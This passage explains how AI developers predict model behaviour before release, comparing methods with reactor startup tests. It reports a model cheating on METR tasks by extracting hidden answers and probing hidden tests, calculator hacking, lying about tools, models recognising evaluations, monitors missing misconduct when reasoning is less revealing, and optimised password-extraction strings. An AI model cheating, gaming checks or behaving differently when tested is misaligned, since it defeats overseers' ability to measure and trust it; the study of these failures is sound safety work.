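The effort setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it changes the score by up to 45 points, and more effort doesn't always raise the score, since low effort did worse than none. OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

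Other models show the same sensitivity. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard.

Both of Astra's scores could be right. Each has to be compared with a prediction made for the same conditions, as do the two worths that Westinghouse measured for control bank B. A prediction for ARC-AGI-3 would therefore have to specify the harness and the effort setting. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them.

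Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize tested about 500 people and expected AI models to keep needing more moves than people, even in games the models could solve. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure, because the uncertainty came from the model's own behaviour. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover details of the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

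| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. On a trend that doubles every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress, so the same model could look ordinary or far ahead of the trend. Counting cheating as failure may hide an ability to solve the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for a task the model did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

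METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The scores were evidence about Sol, but the trend was only an expectation. In a reactor startup test, an operator whose boron instrument had failed could not substitute the predicted value for a measurement.

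Fixing the scoring rule in advance would settle which of the three figures to compare with a prediction, but it would not make that figure easy to predict. METR believes the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. To predict Sol's time horizon under the usual rule, a developer would have needed to predict both how well the model could code and how often it would cheat.

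## Predicting how often a released AI model will misbehave

A benchmark can measure how often a model cheats on that benchmark's tasks. After release, people use the model for far more than any benchmark covers. They care about the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of the model's replies after release that show a defined unwanted behaviour, such as claiming to have searched the web without doing so.

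OpenAI has a method, called Deployment Simulation, for predicting before release how often a model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on several versions of GPT-5. Its table of predicted and measured rates looks much like one from a reactor's startup report.

### Replaying old conversations

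The researchers start with conversations that people have had with the company's current model. They pick user messages at random, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply.

In an invented example, a user discusses a household budget with the old model and then asks it to look up this year's tax rates. The new model receives the conversation up to and including that request. It might look up the rates, or it might make them up and claim to have looked.

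An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any they find to the list and fix a grader for each behaviour, which is a set of instructions that another model, GPT-5 Thinking, follows to decide whether a reply shows it. If the grader flags K of N replies, the predicted rate is:

(K + ½)/(N + 1)

Adding ½ and 1 keeps the predicted rate above zero when a behaviour has no cases. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's replies to real users.

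Using the same grader for both sets of replies makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all lies in both sets, the two rates can agree while both are too low. Rod exchange has a similar weakness, because the design code contributes to both the prediction and the measurement.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, but in real use, a bad reply can change what the user writes next. In early trials, simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

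### When the researchers made their predictions

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data had between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

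The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as lying about tools.

Only the GPT-5.4 predictions were a real test, because the researchers made those for earlier models retrospectively. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered the final set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates.

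After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the simulation with. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse, which is some evidence that the team wasn't choosing corrections to suit itself.

### How close the predictions came

The researchers calculate each error by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5 across all the releases. The table shows ten of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

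| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, measured | Error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
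| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

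The median error across all 20 GPT-5.4 predictions was also about 1.5. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error, but a worst error of about 5, compared with 21 for the predictions. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption, and the results did not support it.

They tested the hypothesis with a score for how surprising the measured count would be if the predicted rate p were right:

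−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

Here K is the number of cases in N real replies, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. Its better score on lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of them. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change that much.

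In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for a set of "challenging prompts". These are messages on which earlier models had misbehaved, and OpenAI already used them in its safety reports. The 13 cases come from three releases and include only harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

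Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases, and the challenging prompts were right in seven. The simulation still looks better, but its advantage is smaller than it appears from the percentages and is based on very few cases.

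### What a tolerance of 1.5 would accept

Suppose a developer predicts a rate of 10 bad replies in 100,000 and allows an error of up to a factor of 1.5. Any measured rate between 6.7 and 15 in 100,000 would pass, which is about 670 to 1,500 bad replies in ten million. A rate of 16 would fail, and so would a rate of 6, even though users would welcome it, because the tolerance applies in both directions, like a reactor's review criterion. Kewaunee's 15% tolerance on a control rod bank, applied to the same prediction, would accept only 8.5 to 11.5 in 100,000.

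A much tighter tolerance would make little sense for a rate this low, because chance alone can shift the measured rate by nearly the whole tolerance. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies will contain 20 cases on average, but the actual number will usually fall between 12 and 29, which gives a measured rate of 6 to 14.5 in 100,000. For a behaviour 20 times as common, the same sample would contain about 400 cases, and chance would usually shift the rate by no more than 10%. A sensible tolerance would therefore be wider for rare behaviours, much as Vogtle allowed its weakest rod banks a fixed 100 pcm instead of 15%.

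Eleven of the 20 GPT-5.4 predictions would meet a tolerance of 1.5. In the other nine, the model misbehaved more often than predicted. If the errors were random, some of those nine predictions should have been too high, so the simulation is probably biased to underestimate misbehavior, which is the dangerous kind of error.

OpenAI has since found a way to reduce the effect of such a bias. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model family two families later, compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's measured rates. An error that raises or lowers both simulated rates by the same factor then cancels out, as a shared error does in a calculated rod worth. OpenAI used this comparison to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful mental health replies would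 fall by about 40%.

It treated a change as significant if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. With ten behaviours, such a rule produces one false alarm on average if none of them has changed.

### Calculator hacking

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was about a behaviour seen a few months earlier in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic and behaved as though it had done a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers intended.

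When Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. In the same period, the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculate that it would have caught any new behaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000. That calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample, and one success is weak evidence for that assumption.

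Finding a behaviour was also easier than predicting its rate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. OpenAI describes the method's largest errors as "roughly 10x larger" than the median error of 1.5x, or about 15x, so this error was larger than that description implies.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own users. A perfect simulation would reproduce the measured rates, so any difference must come from chance or from the simulated surroundings, such as the software that runs the model or the tools it can use. The researchers then compared these new replies with GPT-5.4's replies in the older GPT-5.2 conversations to see the effect of changes in what people ask.

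The test surroundings caused most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault, which they have since corrected, was running the model through different software from the real ChatGPT. In reactor terms, the prediction failed mostly because the model of the plant was inadequate, and less because the inputs were wrong. When the developer owns the plant, the plant model is usually easier to fix than the inputs.

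### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, and the measured rate of misbehaviour will then be too low. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also searched the model's private reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its conduct and, separately, for any mention of how its work would be graded or supervised.

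| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | Reasoning about grading or supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
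| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

When asked, the model could almost always identify a traditional test, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question. It labelled simulated conversations as tests no more often than real ones. This is the strongest point in the method's favour, because a model that can't tell a simulation from real use has no basis for behaving differently in the simulation.

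Tests came up in the reasoning slightly less often in the simulation than in real use. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and a simulation without realistic tools may contain fewer such surprises.

A simulation that was realistic enough for GPT-5.2 may not be realistic enough for a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that in simulated programming work, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, real tasks was 0.76%, but those tasks came from several models, so the comparison with Astra is not exact. However, OpenAI also found almost identical rates of reasoning about grading and supervision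 in real and simulated work.

### Simulating coding agents

Programming work is harder to simulate than chat. A coding agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, reading and editing files, running programs and contacting other services. Developers can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to predict. They also can't restore every outside system to its state at the time of the original task.

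Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this tool simulator produces a plausible response. The researchers gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some outside services. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might be better at telling the two apart. In the GPT-5.6 and Astra reports, the judge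 was GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked the simulated version about 42% of the time.

OpenAI has used these simulations mainly to compare each new model with the last. The results concern severity 3, conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission:

- In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the severity 3 rate was 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 showed slightly more minor misbehaviour.
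- GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began using Sol, OpenAI saw increases of a similar size in their real work.
- Astra had 34 flagged replies in 54,218 tasks, and Sol had 73 in the same tasks.

The result for Sol is useful because it compares a simulated change with real use before the public release. Staff who try a model first can provide a measurement that would otherwise come only from customers, though staff use the model differently than customers do.

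The improvement with Astra is hard to explain by chance alone, but part of it may not be real. The monitor that flags misbehaviour relies on the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. With less evidence available, the monitor will raise fewer flags even if the conduct is the same. Similarly, a reactor engineer who switched to a less sensitive detector would have to correct for the change before concluding that the flux had fallen.

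### Checking with public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's study because its users' conversations are private, but they can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these WildChat conversations, then compared the misbehavior rates with those in real use. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is a weak signal, but the conversations were two to three years old and many were very short.

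*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the check to five models and 19 behaviours, and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. For a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000, that range is about 1 to 110. An outside auditor could use such an estimate to tell a common behaviour from a rare one, but not to check whether a developer's figure of 10 should have been 20.

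WildChat brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the original conversations took place long before that behaviour existed. It worked much less well for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six such behaviours were about 37 times those for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment behaviours, which include those six, unless they calculated the two averages differently.

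Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

The researchers also compared 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in an Anthropic comparison based on invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

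### How this differs from a reactor prediction

In Deployment Simulation, researchers run the finished model on old inputs and count how often it misbehaves. They predict that future conversations and conditions will resemble the simulated ones. Unlike a reactor's design code, which starts from a description of the core, the method uses no description of how OpenAI built the model.

The method is therefore closer to a reactor's zero-power test than to its design calculation. With both the method and the test, people run the real system in safer conditions to learn about normal operation. A good match between predicted and measured rates shows that the conditions were similar, not that anyone understands why the model behaves as it does. OpenAI could predict that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 without knowing what in its training had caused the change.

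The two checks also happen at different stages. If a reactor's measurements at zero power miss the predictions, it can be kept from going to full power. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates between 7 and 21 days after release, when people were already using it, so a miss can only lead to a repair or a better prediction next time. A company can still hold a model back before release if the simulated rate is high.

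The rate of a typical behaviour also varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from users, and some may have come from OpenAI, which adjusts the models' standing instructions after release. Nobody can specify a month of conversations as exactly as the conditions in a reactor at hot zero power. Basing predictions on the most recent conversations should help, but it won't account for a new feature that changes what people ask for, or reveal behaviours too rare to appear in the sample.

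A record of past predictions is also harder to build when the method keeps changing. OpenAI published predicted rates for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By July, according to OpenAI, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those predictions fairly with the measured rates. It instead reported how closely a new simulation of GPT-5.5 reproduced the real rates, with median errors of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those errors reflect how well the simulation reproduces the model's surroundings, but they leave out the error that arises when users' conversations change after a prediction is made. OpenAI could have kept the old graders running alongside the new ones until it had checked the April predictions.

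### Predicting behaviour from training data

A prediction closer to a reactor designer's would start from what goes into the model. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, offer a way to do this for traits such as a tendency to flatter the user.

As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a personality trait corresponds roughly to a direction in these numbers. Software can find the direction from a written description of the trait, by collecting activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

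v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Developers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing, or weaken it by subtracting one. They can also measure how far the activations point along v, as a warning that the trait is appearing. Later researchers extracted ten such vectors, two for each dimension of the Big Five personality model used in psychology, and combined them to control several traits at once.

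To apply the idea to training data, a developer runs the existing model on the replies it is about to learn from and measures how far they point along v, then does the same with the replies the model would have written itself. If the training replies point much further towards flattery, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. The developer can remove the worst examples before training.

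Even a perfect correlation between this measure and later behaviour would not give a misbehaviour rate. Suppose three sets of training data score 1, 2 and 3 for flattery, and the trained models flatter users in 10, 20 and 30 of every 100,000 replies. The correlation is 1, but it would also be 1 if the models flattered users in 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 of every 100,000 replies. To predict a rate, the developer would need a formula fitted to earlier models and evidence that it held for the new one.

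The method also requires someone to name the trait first. Nobody would have looked for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, and a narrow habit with one tool may not correspond to a personality trait. The method works best when the developer has the training replies in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies during training, so there is no finished set to examine beforehand.

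A developer could still check persona vectors and Deployment Simulation against each other. If persona vectors applied to the training data predicted more flattery, but the simulation of the finished model showed no increase, the developer would have a missed prediction to explain before releasing the model.

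## Predicting failures too rare to see in testing

Deployment Simulation can estimate a rate only for behaviour that appears in its sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the example of a chat model that gives a harmful answer to one message in a hundred million. A test of a million messages will probably miss this failure, but it will occur about a hundred times in ten billion messages after release.

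Developers can still look for near misses. A language model generates words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to several small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always generated the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

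In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this hidden probability to make forecasts. They measure how the highest probabilities rise as they test more queries, then extend the trend to the number of queries they expect after release.

### Extending the line

For each test query, the researchers estimate p, the probability that the model's answer will be harmful. They can sample many answers and count the harmful ones, or pick one particular harmful answer and calculate its probability directly from the model. They then convert p into a score:

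ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher risk. The score is −1.93 when p is 0.001, −1.53 when p is 0.01 and 0.37 when p is 0.5.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and estimate S for each, the share of all queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

ln S = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

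The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. The last step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the largest values tend towards a Gumbel distribution, whose upper end is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with scaling laws, without a proof, that language models behave this way. They then check the forecasts against measurements.

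On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.01, so −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or two thirds of its earlier value. The remaining rows of the table are forecasts made by repeating this step.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
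|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

So a developer whose worst query out of 1,000 in testing produced a harmful answer 1% of the time should expect the worst query out of a million to produce one 25% of the time. But the forecast is sensitive to the test results. If the worst test query had produced a harmful answer 0.5% of the time, the forecast would be 9%.

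The same line gives the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. It also helps to estimate the chance that at least one of n queries produces a harmful answer when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. With 10,000 queries that each have a p of 1 in 10,000, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

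In their largest test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before post-training.

The forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A few very bad forecasts must have raised the average, because 72% were within a factor of ten. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

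These tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each topic. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the real risk was higher than measured. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained an essential keyword. The average error was much smaller, a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

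In a further test, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as an instruction to act as a sales or medical assistant. They then tested the same model under these instructions, using multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the average error in the forecast probability as 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But those averages include cases in which the bad answer had already become the more likely one during testing. In the other cases, which are the ones where a developer needs a forecast, the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

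The range of the forecasts matters as much as their accuracy. Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, because checking longer forecasts would have cost too much. They suggest that reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and they had checked forecasts over at most about a thousandfold increase.

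The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when an attack fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts have no uncertainty range, so a developer would have to base any tolerance on the errors in past forecasts.

### Why the forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. They compare the forecast score with the highest score that occurs in a much larger set of queries, and divide the difference into parts:

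forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term + occupancy term + remainder

The **rank term** is noise from the small number of test queries. Its size depends on how widely a model's top scores spread, but it otherwise behaves the same for every model. With ten points on the line, it makes the forecast too high on average. The method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if one query in 1,001 would exceed it, but the true figure, averaged on the plot's logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the plotted figure is about one in 100 and the true figure about one in 105. The line is too steep because its top is plotted as less rare than it is. A different plotting rule would remove this bias, but not the scatter around it.

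The **curvature term** appears when the scores don't follow a straight line. The forecast is too high if the scores level off beyond the test set, and too low if they climb faster and faster.

The **occupancy term** appears when the test set happens to contain no example of a rare, dangerous kind of query. The line then describes only ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low. The error has the same cause as the surprises at unfamiliar reactors, where the designers' experience didn't cover what was in the core.

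The remainder is small for most of the distributions that Schwarzer and Niekum examined, but for some it is as large as the rank term.

The forecast therefore tends to be too high when the test set is representative. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only a third of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite on WildChat, the public collection of conversations. For messages labeled toxic in that collection, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In the example they plot, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

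A better formula can't solve the occupancy problem. If the scores of common queries carry little information about the scores of rare ones, no calculation based only on common queries will predict the rare queries' scores.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They fit the line to the small set, measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error.

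Without a further rule, training could make a model more predictable by making it worse. If the forecast for the worst query is 1% and the real figure is 50%, training can close the gap by making the worst query safer or by making ordinary queries more dangerous. An early version of the paper by Schwarzer and Niekum reports the second outcome in a run with no protection against it. Before training, the forecast for the worst query was about 35% and the actual figure was about 93%. After training, both were about 98%, so the forecast was accurate but the model was slightly more dangerous.

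To prevent this, they use an "improving-only mask". For each query, the training software calculates how a change to the model would affect the score, and uses the change only if the score would fall. Because all queries share the same parameters, a change that makes one query safer can still make another riskier.

The researchers tested the method on a password game. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password in its standing instructions and told it never to reveal the password. Most of the queries were moderately clever attempts to get the password, but about 0.3% ended with a string of characters that software had optimised to make the model reveal it. The forecast used 44 queries, usually with none of these strings among them, to predict how bad the worst of 891 other queries would be. Those 891 usually included some of the optimised strings.

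On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which shrank the typical error to roughly an eighth of its original size. Training the model directly to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. So did leaving the model unchanged and correcting the forecast by the errors seen on the training passwords, much as reactor designers apply a bias to a boron prediction. The method lowered the highest leak probability about as much as direct training did.

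The method also damaged the model less. Afterwards, the model still answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary questions normally, while the directly trained models answered zero to nine.

The other experiment used a program that moves through an 8 by 8 grid towards a goal while avoiding traps. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. A test set of 96 layouts usually contains none of the dangerous ones, and a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three. The risk score is how far the program falls short of the best possible result on a layout. Here the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the researchers simply trained the program to do better. After they corrected both forecasts for past errors, the factors were 52 and 26 respectively. The program also became better at the task.

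### Squeezing the scores together

Part of the improvement arose because the training squeezed the scores closer together, in addition to making leaks less likely by tens of orders of magnitude. If all the scores lie in a narrow range, no forecast can be far wrong, even if the line fits badly. Schwarzer and Niekum consider this a valid gain but also a large change to the model.

They therefore developed a gentler version called minimal-change training. It lets a score that has fallen rise again, but penalises any rise above its original value. It also penalises changes in the spread of the highest scores. The table compares the two versions on a harder password game and on the toxic WildChat messages. The fourth column removes the gain from squeezing, so a value below 1 means the forecast became worse by this measure.

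| Test | Training | Reduction in squared error | Reduction without squeezing | Fall in the worst query's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | Improving-only mask | 185 times | 0.20 | 45 orders of magnitude |
| Password game | Minimal change | 4.4 times | 3.5 | 2.6 orders of magnitude |
| WildChat | Improving-only mask | 6.4 times | 0.18 | 46 orders of magnitude |
| WildChat | Minimal change | 3.2 times | 3.2 | 1.7 orders of magnitude |

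The researchers warn that other ways of removing the gain from squeezing the risks together would give different numbers. Even so, the large factors seem to come mostly from lower and more tightly packed risks, and the smaller ones from a tail that really is straighter. With minimal-change training, the WildChat forecast improved for 33 of the 40 groups of messages held out of training. In every group, at least one message became riskier, by up to a factor of ten, although this gentler training is also meant to prevent that.

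### Is this a fair way to pass?

Training a model until the forecast comes true can be reasonable, since reactor owners also make their systems easier to predict. They keep each reload close to earlier ones, and the NRC lets some of them skip the rod worth measurement only if they do. Schwarzer and Niekum likewise changed the system and left the forecasting method alone. If a developer kept adjusting the formula until it matched the results, the match would prove nothing about the next model.

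The route is fair only if the model's worst behaviour doesn't get worse and the final test uses queries that played no part in training. When Schwarzer and Niekum kept the same division of queries throughout, training raised the scores of the particular queries in the small set and left those in the large set unchanged. The forecast matched only because the model had, in effect, memorised the test, so they now draw a new division at every step. A developer who knew which queries an assessor would use could produce the same false agreement, on purpose or by accident.

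A harder problem is that the training queries must already include the rare, dangerous kind. In the password game, the final test used new passwords, but the model had trained on the same five types of query. The result shows that training can make a known danger predictable from a test set that lacks it. It gives little reason to expect the same for dangers nobody has thought of, which are the ones that would make the original forecast fail worst. The software also optimised the dangerous strings against the original model, so an attacker who optimised new strings against the trained model might find some that work.

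The experiments are also small. The reported improvements are in models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models. A password leak or an offensive first word is also much easier to score than a long piece of harmful work by an agent.

### Estimating rare failures directly

Other researchers try to produce the rare failures in the laboratory and work out how often they would occur in use. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They build a less safe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, as developers do with persona vectors, and collect harmful answers from that version. They then give each answer a weight, which is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one:

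p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. P and U are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the real and the unsafe model. If 20 of 100 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the real model is one thousandth as likely to give each of them, the estimate is 20 × 0.001/100, or 1 in 5,000.

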